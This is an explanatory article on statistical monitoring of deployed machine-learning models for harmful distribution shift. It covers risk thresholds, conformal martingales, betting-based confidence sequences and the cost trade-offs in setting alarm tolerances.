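# Detecting harmful distribution shift: risk thresholds, alarms and average time to alarm

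## What makes a distribution shift harmful?

Distribution shift is a change in the data that a machine-learning model receives after its developers have tested it. For example, a hospital's patients may get older, or a music service's customers may start to listen less. Some shifts make the model's predictions worse, others don't affect their quality, and a few improve them. Risk monitoring means tracking a model's performance while people are using it and raising an alarm once there is enough evidence that performance has become unacceptable.

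Alarms are disruptive, so it matters what sets them off. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma et al., 2025) gives the examples of an alarm that stops a production line and one that makes a lender turn applicants down by default. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai et al., 2026), an alarm may lead to retraining or replacing the model. An operator who does any of this because of a harmless change has some reason to ignore the next alarm.

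### Data, loss and risk

A data distribution describes which cases occur and how often. Each case has an input X, such as a patient's age and laboratory results, and a label Y, which is the correct answer, such as whether the patient has sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). *Source data* are the labelled cases the developers used to test the model before release. *Deployment data* are the cases that arrive afterwards, and their distribution may change from day to day.

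The *loss* scores a single prediction from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the model outputs a probability, the loss can be the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so that a forecast of 0.8 for something that then happens costs 0.04. The *risk* is the expected loss under a given data distribution:

R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where f is the model and ℓ the loss. With the right-or-wrong loss, the risk is simply the error rate. It depends on the model and the distribution together, so it can move although nobody has touched the model.

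The loss should have an upper bound. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that without one, no sample is enough to estimate the risk reliably unless the analyst makes further assumptions, because the sample could always have missed a very rare case with an enormous loss.

The *source risk* is the model's risk under the conditions of the original test. An operator will usually accept some increase over it, called the tolerance, and the *risk threshold* is the source risk plus the tolerance. A shift is *harmful* if it raises the monitored risk above that threshold. Every other shift is *benign*, including one that improves the model's performance. Whether a shift is harmful depends on the chosen loss and threshold, so the same change in patients can be harmful for one hospital and benign for another.

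### The kind of shift does not settle the matter

Statisticians usually sort shifts by which part of the distribution moved.

- In a *covariate shift* the inputs change, but the relation of label to input stays the same. Example: a hospital starts to see younger patients, and sepsis is as likely at each age as before.
- In a *label shift* the labels change in frequency, but each label still goes with the same kinds of input. Example: more patients have flu in winter, with the usual symptoms.
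- In a *concept shift* the relation of label to input changes. Example: a new microbe makes sepsis more likely in children, while the ages of the patients stay the same.

Real changes tend to mix these types of shift. As Podkopaev and Ramdas note, an epidemic changes how many people are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change the symptoms.

Classifying shifts by type helps in working out what went wrong, but it is much less useful for deciding whether anything did. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sepsis case. A mild covariate shift towards young adults is benign, because the training data contain plenty of them and their sepsis risk is low and easy to predict. A covariate shift towards patients much older than any in the training data is harmful.

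Label shift can go either way as well, and here the arithmetic is short. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulate two overlapping classes, with class 1 making up a quarter of the source data, and take the best possible classifier for that mixture. It leans towards the commoner class. Their formula gives an error rate of about 6% on class 0 and 33% on class 1. If π is the share of class 1 in deployment, the risk is therefore

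R(π) = 0.06 (1 − π) + 0.33 π.

When class 1 makes up 25% of the data, as in the source distribution, the risk is about 13%. The risk drops to about 9% if that share falls to 10%, and doubles to 26% if it rises to 75%. Both cases involve the same classifier and the same type of shift, but in opposite directions.

### A visible shift need not hurt

The income study in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) shows the same thing with data from real people. Cao trained a classifier on 2018 census survey records from California to predict a person's income class, set the risk threshold at 20.1% error, and applied the model to residents of other places. Cao measured how far the inputs had moved as the distance between the average input in each place and the average in California, after putting the features on a common scale.

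| Place | Distance of inputs from California | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| California (held-out records) | 0.019 | 17.1% |
| Oklahoma | 0.489 | 23.0% |
| South Dakota | 0.682 | 27.8% |
| West Virginia | 0.729 | 28.0% |
| Montana | 0.752 | 25.4% |
| Washington DC | 0.761 | 14.9% |

Washington DC is the furthest from California and has the lowest error in the table. South Dakota is slightly closer, but the model is wrong there more than a quarter of the time. Any distance cut-off that flags South Dakota would therefore also flag DC.

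Even a more sophisticated use of the inputs than measuring distance can miss a harmful shift. Cao trained a second model, again on California alone, that used a person's features and the classifier's confidence to predict how likely the classifier was to be wrong. For South Dakota, it predicted an error of about 18.6%, which is on the safe side of the threshold but 9.2 percentage points too low. The extra errors were evidently not ones that the California data would lead one to expect. Cao chose the places in the table partly by their error rates and input distances, so the figures show that large benign shifts and large harmful shifts both exist, but not how common each is.

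How a shift looks to a person is also a poor guide to whether it will harm a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones, counting a distortion as harmful if it raised the error by more than 10 percentage points. The distortions included blurring the digits, drawing zigzags across them and moving them within the frame. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the classifier, even though a person can still read them easily.

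Software faults also make it harder to tell whether a shift is harmful. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) considers a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, and more of them will then leave. But it may also fall because two database tables failed to join and the system filled the gaps with zeros, even though subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases. The size of a fault is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. A failure that blanks out a whole group of columns might barely matter, while a short delay in updating one other feature could do serious damage.

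### Risk can rise while the inputs stay the same

Cao simulated the reverse case by drawing people from the California pool both before and after the change, so the distribution of inputs stayed the same. After the change, Cao reversed each 0-or-1 loss with probability 0.15, turning some right answers into wrong ones and vice versa. This raises the error rate from 17.1% to 0.15 × 0.829 + 0.85 × 0.171, or about 27%, which is nearly as high as South Dakota's. A method that uses only the inputs cannot detect this change, however much data it collects.

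The construction is artificial, but the new microbe in the sepsis example causes the same kind of shift. The same children arrive at the same ages, but the right answers about them have changed.

### Why an alarm for any change is a poor guide

A *hypothesis test* is a rule for deciding from data whether to reject a default claim, called the *null hypothesis*. In risk monitoring, the null hypothesis is that no harmful shift has occurred, and rejecting it means raising the alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no harmful shift has occurred. The *power* of a test is the probability that it raises the alarm when a harmful shift has occurred. Making a monitor raise the alarm more readily increases its power but also makes false alarms more likely.

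Many drift detectors instead test the null hypothesis that the distribution has not changed at all. When such a detector raises an alarm on DC residents, it has correctly detected a change, but this is a false alarm for an operator who wanted to know whether the model still works. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of tests that compare old and new inputs without using labels.

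Real distributions also differ at least slightly from one month to the next, and the more data a change test has, the smaller the differences it can detect. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared sets of chest X-rays while adding more and more male patients to one of them. With 500 images per set, the test never came near the usual 5% significance level. With 4,000, it crossed that level once the added men made up 40% of the set. So whether the test raises an alarm depends heavily on how busy the clinic is, which has nothing to do with whether diagnoses are getting worse.

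### Conformal test martingales

The most developed change test of this sort is the conformal test martingale. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposed using it to decide when to retrain a model. It tests whether the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and a change in the distribution partway through the stream breaks this property.

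The method has three steps.

1. Give each new case a score for how well it fits the model. For a numerical prediction the score can be minus the absolute error, so a large error means a low score.
2. Rank the score among those of the earlier cases. The p-value is roughly the share of cases that fit even worse, so a surprisingly bad case has a p-value near 0. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
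3. Bet against that evenness, starting with a capital of 1. One simple bet multiplies the capital by 1 − (p − 0.5). A p-value of 0.05 then multiplies it by 1.45, and one of 0.95 by 0.55. Over evenly spread p-values the average factor is exactly 1, so nobody can expect to get rich unless the data have changed.

The alarm sounds when the capital reaches a fixed multiple of its starting value. For a false-alarm probability of at most 1%, that multiple is 100.

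The method can miss a harmful shift even though its scores use true labels and reflect the model's errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this with the two-class simulation described above, using 50 runs for each scenario. They first set the share of class 1 to 75% from the first case on. The error rate was twice the source risk throughout, but the capital did not grow because the data came from one fixed distribution and were therefore exchangeable. Putting 100 source cases before the shifted ones helped somewhat, but only a small fraction of the runs raised an alarm.

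They then let the mixture drift slowly. The share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45% in a benign version and from 50% to 85% in a harmful one, both in steps of 5 points every 75 cases. The martingales behaved similarly in the two versions. The formula for R(π) may explain why, since it gives a rise in the error rate of about 9 points in both, from 9% to 18% in the benign version and from 19% to 29% in the harmful one. A method that compares each case with earlier cases in the same stream can detect this rise, but it does not compare the error rate with the 13% at which the model was supposed to operate. Only a steep drift, from 10% to 90%, set off the alarm consistently. Even then, the capital may later shrink as the new conditions become the standard of comparison.

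Other experiments, however, favor conformal martingales. Prinster and colleagues compared them with the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the loss directly, on three datasets with harmful concept shifts. Both methods had a false-alarm probability of 1%. On medical expenditure data, the martingales raised the alarm about 115 cases after the change, while the loss-tracking test took about 475 to 540. The martingales were also more than three times as fast on the other two datasets.

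The two results are compatible. Prinster and colleagues ran the martingale with a calibration set of source cases for comparison, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas ran it with 100 such cases or none. That probably explains much of the gap, though the datasets and betting rules also differed. The martingale's task is also easier because it has to detect a change, while the loss-tracking test has to establish that the risk exceeds a bound.

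Tests that react this quickly can also raise alarms over harmless shifts. In another experiment on the medical expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues introduced a benign covariate shift after the 500th case. The model predicted a range for each person that was meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the shift, the ranges contained it more often, but the standard martingale still raised the alarm, because it tests whether the data are exchangeable, not whether the shift is harmful. Prinster and colleagues' own method, WATCH, reweights the calibration cases to match the new inputs so that a mild covariate shift no longer counts as evidence for an alarm.

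### What change tests are still good for

Everything so far assumes that the operator can measure the loss, but the labels needed to do so often arrive late. Leest and colleagues give the examples of fraud that is discovered only when a customer complains and loans that default months after the lending decision. Until the labels arrive, a change in the inputs may be the only available warning.

Kore and colleagues make the strongest case for taking a detected shift seriously. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and during the arrival of COVID-19. The pandemic changed the images in ways obvious to radiologists, but the disease classifier's overall score, which measures how well it ranks images showing a disease above those that don't, hardly changed. A test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the shift, though with a delay.

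That shift was benign by the definition used here, so an alarm for it would have been false. Kore and colleagues would reply that the overall score is fallible. It averages over 14 diagnoses, and in their simulated shifts performance on individual diagnoses changed more than the averages did. The labels can also become unreliable over time, since software often extracts them from doctors' reports, and the sample can stop matching the patient population. In an example adapted from theirs, a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month and finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If women come to make up 90% of the patients, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the monthly check still shows 9% because it still draws 90 men and 10 women.

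These are good reasons to watch the inputs and to re-evaluate the model's performance, but much weaker reasons to withdraw it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, likewise treats relevant changes in the inputs as a possible trigger for a new evaluation. Cao's monitor follows the same principle. A shift in the inputs can prompt it to obtain more labels, but it can raise the alarm only on the basis of labels.

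## Where should the risk threshold be set?

Once labels arrive, an operator can compare the model's loss with the risk threshold, θ. The right θ depends on how much harm an error does and on what the operator will do when the alarm sounds, so statistics can't settle it. Statistics does matter in setting the threshold the monitor uses, which has to be somewhat higher than the operator's because nobody knows the source risk exactly.

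### Three forms of threshold

Supervised risk monitoring, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, works with three forms of threshold. The operator can add a tolerance to the source risk, θ = R_S + ε_tol, or multiply the source risk by a factor, θ = (1 + ε_tol) R_S. The third option is a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy, whatever the source risk was. The results can differ a lot:

| Source error | Plus 5 points | Times 1.5 | Fixed limit of 20% |
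|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| 30% | 35% | 45% | 20% (exceeded from the start) |

An added tolerance makes sense when each extra error does about the same harm. A tolerance of five percentage points allows 500 more errors per 10,000 cases, whether the model's error rate started at 2% or 30%. But this limit is loose for a very accurate model. If the error rate started at 2%, it would have to more than triple before the shift counted as harmful.

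A threshold set as a multiple of the model's original risk is stricter with accurate models, because it allows them a smaller absolute increase. It also helps when the loss is in units that are hard to interpret. Podkopaev and Ramdas, for example, accept a 10% increase in a score for probability forecasts. The drawback is that the worst models are allowed the largest absolute increase.

A fixed limit makes sense when the requirement comes from outside the model, such as from a contract or from the error rate of the staff who would otherwise do the work. It doesn't require an estimate of the source risk. But it can miss serious deterioration, since a model that started at 2% error could reach 18% without crossing a 20% limit.

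### The loss decides what counts as harm

The error rate gives every mistake the same weight, which is often wrong in medicine. Suppose a sepsis model is used on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis. In testing it misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 80 healthy patients, so its error rate is 10%. After a shift it misses 40 and wrongly flags 50. The error rate has fallen to 9%, so a monitor of the error rate would classify the shift as benign, although the model now misses twice as many sick patients.

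A *class-weighted error* gives mistakes on each class their own weight. If a missed case of sepsis counts as 1 and a false flag as 0.1, the risk in this example rises by about 60%, from 0.028 to 0.045. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend this kind of loss for high-stakes decisions and for data in which one class is much rarer than the other.

The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, also rises when a model's confidence is misplaced. Suppose a model gives half its cases a 90% chance of some event and the other half a 60% chance, and both figures are correct. If every forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", the error rate is 25%. After a shift, the event happens in 75% of the cases in each half. The error rate is still 25%, but the Brier score has risen from 0.165 to 0.21. The shift makes no difference to someone who acts only on the yes or no, but it makes the model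 much less useful to a doctor who treats at 90% and waits at 60%.

The score has several versions when there are more than two classes. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare one that uses all the predicted probabilities with one that uses only the probability of the model's top choice. In their simulated label shifts, the two rose by similar amounts on average, but the top-choice version hardly rose among the hardest cases, where four classes overlapped.

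Some models output a set of candidate answers instead of a single one. The natural loss is then *missed coverage*, which is 1 if the right answer is not in the set and 0 if it is. Podkopaev and Ramdas built such a model for small photographs, aiming to miss the right answer at most 10% of the time, and then added artificial fog to the photographs. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. The model also produced larger sets for foggy photographs, which missed coverage doesn't penalize. A model could therefore keep its coverage while its sets become too large to be useful, so an operator who cares about this has to track set size too.

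### From risk threshold to rejection threshold

The developers know only how the model did on a finite test sample. Suppose its error rate there was 10%, but its true source risk is 13% because the sample happened to contain easy cases. An operator willing to accept an increase of 5 percentage points would set the threshold at 15% and get an alarm after a true increase of just over 2 points.

To guard against this, the monitor replaces the observed source risk with an upper confidence bound, a number that the true source risk exceeds only with a small, chosen probability δ_S. This bound plus the tolerance is the *rejection threshold*. Zhang and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality as one way to calculate the bound. For n independent source cases with losses between 0 and 1, it adds a margin of

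w = √( ln(1/δ_S) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 labelled source cases and a 5% allowed chance that the bound is wrong, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.0387, or about 3.9 percentage points. If the observed error is 10% and the tolerance is 5 points, the rejection threshold is 10 + 3.9 + 5 = 18.9%.

The monitor raises the alarm when a lower bound on the deployment risk exceeds 18.9%. The bound comes from a confidence sequence that stays valid under continual checking. If the true source risk is 10%, the risk threshold is 15%, so a shift that permanently raises the error to 17% is harmful, but the monitor will very probably never raise an alarm for it.

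More source data narrows this gap, but slowly. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as much data. With 4,000 cases, the margin is 1.9 points and the rejection threshold is 16.9%. Halving the margin again takes 16,000 cases. Changing δ_S has much less effect. With 1,000 cases, lowering δ_S from 5% to 2.5% raises the margin only from 3.9 to 4.3 points.

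A tighter bound can reduce the margin as much as extra data can. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so it has to cover the worst case, in which half of them are 0, half are 1, and the variance is 0.25. At an error rate of 10%, the variance is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the average of less variable losses tends to be closer to the true risk. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account and, if the variance were known, would give a margin of about 2.4 points in this example. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 2,600 cases to give the same margin.

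The variance of the losses is also unknown in practice, so *variance-adaptive* bounds estimate it from the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a two-class problem with a source error of about 13% and got a margin of about 2.5 percentage points from 1,000 cases.

None of these margins accounts for an unrepresentative test sample. If the developers tested the model on one hospital's patients and the operator uses it at another, even a tight bound on the source risk applies only to the first hospital's patients.

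### The procedure in software

MAPIE, an open-source Python library for estimating how uncertain predictions are, includes a version of this monitor called RiskMonitoring. The user supplies labels and predictions from a reference set, and the software calculates the rejection threshold. The user then passes in new labelled cases as they become available. Not every case needs a label, and MAPIE's *Exchangeability Tests* suggests labelling some of the production data each month.

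MAPIE's *Exchangeability Testing* documents the defaults. The rejection threshold is the upper bound on the reference risk plus a tolerance of 0.05. The overall false-alarm probability is 5%, split equally between the bound and the monitoring. MAPIE's *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring* runs these defaults on simulated data. The upper bound on the reference error is 8.0%, so the threshold is 13.0%. The monitor processes three streams of 800 cases in batches of 25. It raises no alarm on the stable stream but raises one on each of the other two, where the data change abruptly halfway through or drift slowly.

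Some details of the code matter for anyone who uses it.

- The same tolerance of 0.05 has a very different meaning if the user switches from an added tolerance to a factor. With a source error of 10%, it then allows an increase of half a percentage point instead of 5 points. The factor also multiplies the margin for uncertainty. In the worked example above, a factor of 1.5 gives the same risk threshold of 15% as adding 5 points, but the rejection threshold is 20.8% instead of 18.9%.
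- The software uses Hoeffding's inequality for the reference data, although it uses a variance-adaptive bound for the live data. A user with few reference cases could calculate a tighter bound separately and enter the threshold by hand.
- The code halves the false-alarm probability even when the user enters the threshold by hand. This is right if the threshold came from an earlier reference sample, as in the simulated example. If it is a fixed limit such as 20% error, there is no source risk to estimate, and the monitor is more cautious than it needs to be.

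### Too low or too high

The margin and the confidence sequence protect the operator from random noise, but not from a badly chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, a lasting rise in the error rate from 10.0% to 10.3% is a harmful shift by definition. A monitor with a good estimate of the source risk and enough deployment data will eventually detect it and raise a statistically correct alarm, but the rise is too small for the alarm to be useful in practice.

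In the two-class simulation from the previous section, with no tolerance, any share of class 1 above the 25% in the source data counts as harmful. A tolerance of 5 points raises that boundary to about 44%, and a tolerance of 10 points raises it to just over 60%. If the share of class 1 normally varies between 20% and 40% over the year, an operator with no tolerance will retrain the model in response to ordinary seasonal changes. An operator with labelled data from past months can check how much the risk usually varies and set the tolerance above that.

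If the threshold is too high, real harm goes undetected. In Cao's income study, the model's error rate was 17.1% in California. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the shifts to Oklahoma, Montana, South Dakota and West Virginia all count as harmful. With a tolerance of 10, the shifts to Oklahoma and Montana count as benign, although the model makes about a third to a half more errors there than in California.

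*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a system that warns of declining performance, although its threshold applies to a warning score, not to the risk itself. At the most sensitive setting, 58% of the warnings matched a real decline, and the system caught 48% of the declines. At the strictest setting, 74% of the warnings were correct, but the system caught fewer than 9% of the declines. The paper suggests the most sensitive setting for safety-critical uses. Even at that setting, the system missed more than half of the declines, which suggests that the score was weak and that no choice of threshold could have made up for it.

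### Weighing the costs

A simple calculation gives a first idea of the right tolerance. Suppose that responding to an alarm costs C, that each error costs c, and that the model will handle N more cases before its next planned update. If retraining would bring the risk back to its old level, it pays for itself once the risk has risen by more than

ε = C / (c N).

If retraining costs $60,000, each error costs $20 and 60,000 cases are still to come, retraining pays for itself once the error rate has risen by 5 percentage points. If each error costs $200, a rise of half a point is enough. A tolerance that small is hard to act on, because by Hoeffding's inequality it would take about 60,000 source cases just to bring the margin of error down to half a point. When errors are that expensive, the size of the test set limits what the monitor can detect more than the tolerance does.

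The formula leaves out, among other things, how the risk will change in the future. If the risk has risen because of a flu wave that will be over in a month, retraining may cost more than it saves. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) accounts for this by basing the decision on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and a forecast of the model's future performance. Timing can matter even when no one is paid to label data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a radio receiver that relies on an estimate of how its channel behaves. Updating the estimate too often wastes computation and transmission time, and updating it too late causes decoding errors.

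False alarms also cost money, and the usual targets for them may be far too lax. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that stop and reset a robot when they predict it will fail at a task. For two robot-control models, it calculates the break-even false-alarm rate, above which stopping the robot costs more than it saves, given how often the robot fails and how early the monitor detects a failure. These rates were 1.01% and 0.45%. The monitor had been tuned to a conventional target of 5%, and its actual rates were about 7% for both models, so using it was a net loss. These monitors assess single attempts at a task, not a model's average loss over months, so the break-even rates don't apply to risk monitoring, but conventional targets may be far too lax there too.

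### Is there anything better to switch to?

The cost formula also assumes that retraining lowers the error rate. But if a hospital's patients have become harder to diagnose, the error rate will rise and perhaps no new model could lower it.

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, therefore propose testing the *optimality gap* instead. They consider decisions that an organisation optimized once and then kept, such as a division of shelf space or a map of police zones. The gap is the expected cost of the old decision under present conditions, minus the expected cost of the best decision available now. An alarm is due when the gap exceeds a tolerance τ. A rise in cost that no alternative could have avoided doesn't widen the gap, but the gap does grow when a better decision becomes available, even if the old one costs no more than before.

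The RADAR method first infers from the old decision how the organisation weighs its goals, for example avoiding shortages against avoiding unsold stock. It then uses half of the new data to find the best decision for present conditions, and the other half to compare that decision with the old one.

In one experiment, a shop divides its shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories, and pictures of products represent customers' demand. Zheng and colleagues first changed which kinds of clothes and shoes customers wanted, but kept the demand for each group the same. With this shift at full strength, a test for any change in the pictures raised an alarm in all 50 runs, while RADAR raised one in 6%. They then changed the demand for the groups so that a different division became better but the cost of the old one hardly changed. RADAR detected this shift in 74% of runs, and a test of the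 cost alone detected it in 6%.

RADAR was also applied to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 to March 2019. It first raised an alarm in June 2016. The plan that replaced the old zones reduced the imbalance in workload by 43%, so a better option existed by then. A test for any change in the data raised an alarm at every check from the start.

The evidence from Zheng and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that tracking risk alone reveals almost nothing about whether a decision is still worth keeping. The risk test in their experiments only compared average costs before and after, without the tolerance that Podkopaev and Ramdas build in, and the comparison in Atlanta was with a test of the data, not of risk. The two approaches also serve different purposes. If a diagnostic model's errors have doubled, doctors need to know, even if nobody could build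 a better model. The optimality gap is the better guide to whether retraining is worth the money, but estimating it for a predictive model would take enough new labelled data to train a competitive replacement.

### Thresholds in practice

Most published tolerances are round numbers without a calculation behind them. Podkopaev and Ramdas use 5 or 10 points in most of their experiments, and MAPIE's default is 5. Zheng and colleagues allow a gap of 10% in the shelf-space experiment and 20% for the police zones. They justify the larger figure by the high cost of redrawing the zones, but leave it to future research to calculate the tolerance from such costs.

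Monitoring in hospitals seems to be even less systematic. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes current monitoring of clinical AI as ad hoc, sporadic and reactive. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) surveyed staff who deal with alerts about slow software, and they were split on whether a missed alert is as bad as a false one. One wanted no missed alerts because users suffer the consequences. Another pointed out that false alerts make people lose confidence in the system.

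Such disagreements are easier to settle before anything has gone wrong. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) proposes that firms decide in advance when a deteriorating model counts as failed, just as they already limit how long a service may be down. The main reason to decide early is that an operator who already has a 16% error rate and faces the bill for retraining has an obvious motive to call 17% acceptable. The statistical case is weaker, because the confidence bounds on the risk don't depend on the tolerance and so stay valid if the operator changes it partway through monitoring.

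## How does a monitor decide to raise an alarm?

An ordinary confidence bound on the deployment risk is only reliable for a single check. A simple monitor could recalculate this bound each morning, as labelled cases accumulate, and raise the alarm as soon as the bound is above the fixed rejection threshold. The bound would then be unreliable, because the monitor may make hundreds of checks.

### The trouble with repeated checking

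Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1940s. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace it to studies of extra-sensory perception, where researchers could keep collecting data until they got a significant result. The practice is still common. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

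Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated how repeated checking affects a monitor. They drew up to 1,000 random zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and calculated a lower confidence bound on the mean. The ordinary bound is the average minus 1.28 standard errors, which should leave a 10% chance that the bound is above the true mean. This held when they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance. They then recalculated it as the data came in and counted a run as a failure if the bound had been above the true mean at any check so far. Over 1,000 runs, the failure rate soon passed 10%. In a risk monitor, each such failure could be a false alarm. A bound designed for continual checking kept the failure rate within 10% in both settings.

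Each check is another chance for random noise to push the bound too high. If ten checks used separate data, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Successive checks of a growing sample share most of their data, so the probability rises more slowly. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the average will eventually be too high by more than 1.28 standard errors, or any other fixed number of them, so an ordinary bound is certain to fail if the checks continue indefinitely.

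### Splitting the error allowance

One valid solution is to give each check a share of the total error allowance. If the shares add up to 10%, the probability that at least one check fails is at most 10%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*).

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways to divide the allowance δ. The first halves the share at each check, so check i gets δ/2ⁱ. The second gives check i a share of 6δ/(π²i²), which shrinks more slowly. For their example, with a check every 25 draws, the table gives the margin that the bound subtracts from the average under each method, calculated with the normal approximation.

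| Method | Margin at 10th check (250 draws) | Margin at 40th check (1,000 draws) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (invalid) | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Shares of 6δ/(π²i²) | 10.0 points | 6.1 points |
| Shares of δ/2ⁱ | 11.5 points | 11.4 points |

With halving, the shares shrink so fast that they cancel the benefit of extra data. A monitor that used this method would never detect a rise of 10 points, however long it ran. The other split's margin shrinks with more data, but at 1,000 draws it is still three times the uncorrected margin.

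The union bound is wasteful because it adds up the checks' failure probabilities as if the failures never overlapped. The 40th and 41st checks, for example, share 1,000 of their draws, so if one fails, the other probably does too. The bound designed for continual checking was tighter than either split at every sample size Podkopaev and Ramdas considered. It also allows a check at any moment, while a split allowance covers only scheduled checks.

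### Betting against a claim about the risk

That bound comes from an imaginary betting game. The conformal test martingale described earlier uses bets that the data are changing, but a risk monitor can directly use bets that the risk is higher than some value m.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After t cases it is

W_t(m) = [1 + λ₁(Z₁ − m)] × [1 + λ₂(Z₂ − m)] × … × [1 + λ_t(Z_t − m)],

where Z_i is the loss on case i and λ_i is the stake. The gambler has to choose each stake before seeing the loss it applies to. Stakes between 0 and 1/m ensure that the wealth never becomes negative.

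With m = 20% and a stake of 1, each wrong prediction by the model multiplies the wealth by 1.8, and each right one multiplies it by 0.8. If the true error rate is 20%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the error rate is below 20%, the gambler loses on average. If the error rate is 40%, the wealth typically grows by about 10% per case and reaches 40 after about 36 cases.

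The stake affects how fast the wealth grows. With a stake of 3, a wrong prediction multiplies the wealth by 3.4 and a right one multiplies it by 0.4. At an error rate of 40%, the wealth typically shrinks, even though the gambler is correctly betting that the risk is above 20%. Ramdas and colleagues recommend choosing stakes that maximize the expected logarithm of the wealth. A poorly chosen stake delays the alarm but doesn't make false alarms more likely.

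A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. If the two are always equal, it is also a *martingale*. The gambler's wealth is a supermartingale if the risk is m or less at every step.

### Ville's inequality

The limit on false alarms comes from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a supermartingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, then

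P(W_t ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops playing once the wealth reaches 1/δ. The game is at best fair, so the expected wealth after n rounds is still at most 1. Let p be the probability that the gambler has reached 1/δ by then. Those cases alone contribute at least p/δ to the expected wealth, so p/δ ≤ 1, which means p ≤ δ. This is true for every n.

So if the risk is at most 20%, the gambler has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 40. A wealth of 40 is therefore good evidence that the risk is above 20%, no matter how often anyone has checked the gambler's wealth.

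*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same rule to AI agents that look up documents and use software tools. Its running score is a product of exponential factors that grow when the risk of a step or run is above the target. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/δ, and the operator can check the score after every lookup or tool call.

### From wealth to a confidence sequence

A monitor needs a lower bound on the risk, which takes more than a test of one value. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, get the bound by playing a separate game for every possible value of m and ruling out each value at which the wealth has reached 1/δ. Suppose that a model makes 30 errors in 100 cases, the stake is always 1 and δ is 2.5%:

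| Candidate risk m | Wealth after 100 cases | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | about 1,190 | yes |
| 18% | 59 | yes |
| 20% | 7.5 | no |
| 25% | 0.04 | no |

The wealth falls as m rises and equals 40 when m is about 18.4%, so the lower bound is about 18.4%. The bound can be above the true risk only if the gambler's wealth has reached 40 in the game where m equals the true risk. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most 2.5%.

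Repeating the calculation after each case gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) that this guarantee is equivalent to having a bound that holds at a single time chosen by any rule. An operator can therefore stop, continue or take an extra look for any reason without invalidating the guarantee.

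An interval that allows repeated checks has a wider margin than one designed for a single check. One version that Howard and colleagues developed stays less than twice as wide as the single-check interval while the sample grows 100,000-fold.

The betting method is also general. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that every test martingale for the mean of losses between 0 and 1 has the form of W_t. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the classical Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the method.

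### When the risk drifts

The betting bound assumes that the expected loss stays the same from case to case, but other features of the distribution may change. The bound remained valid when Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tested it on data whose variance rose about twentyfold partway through while the mean stayed at 0.5.

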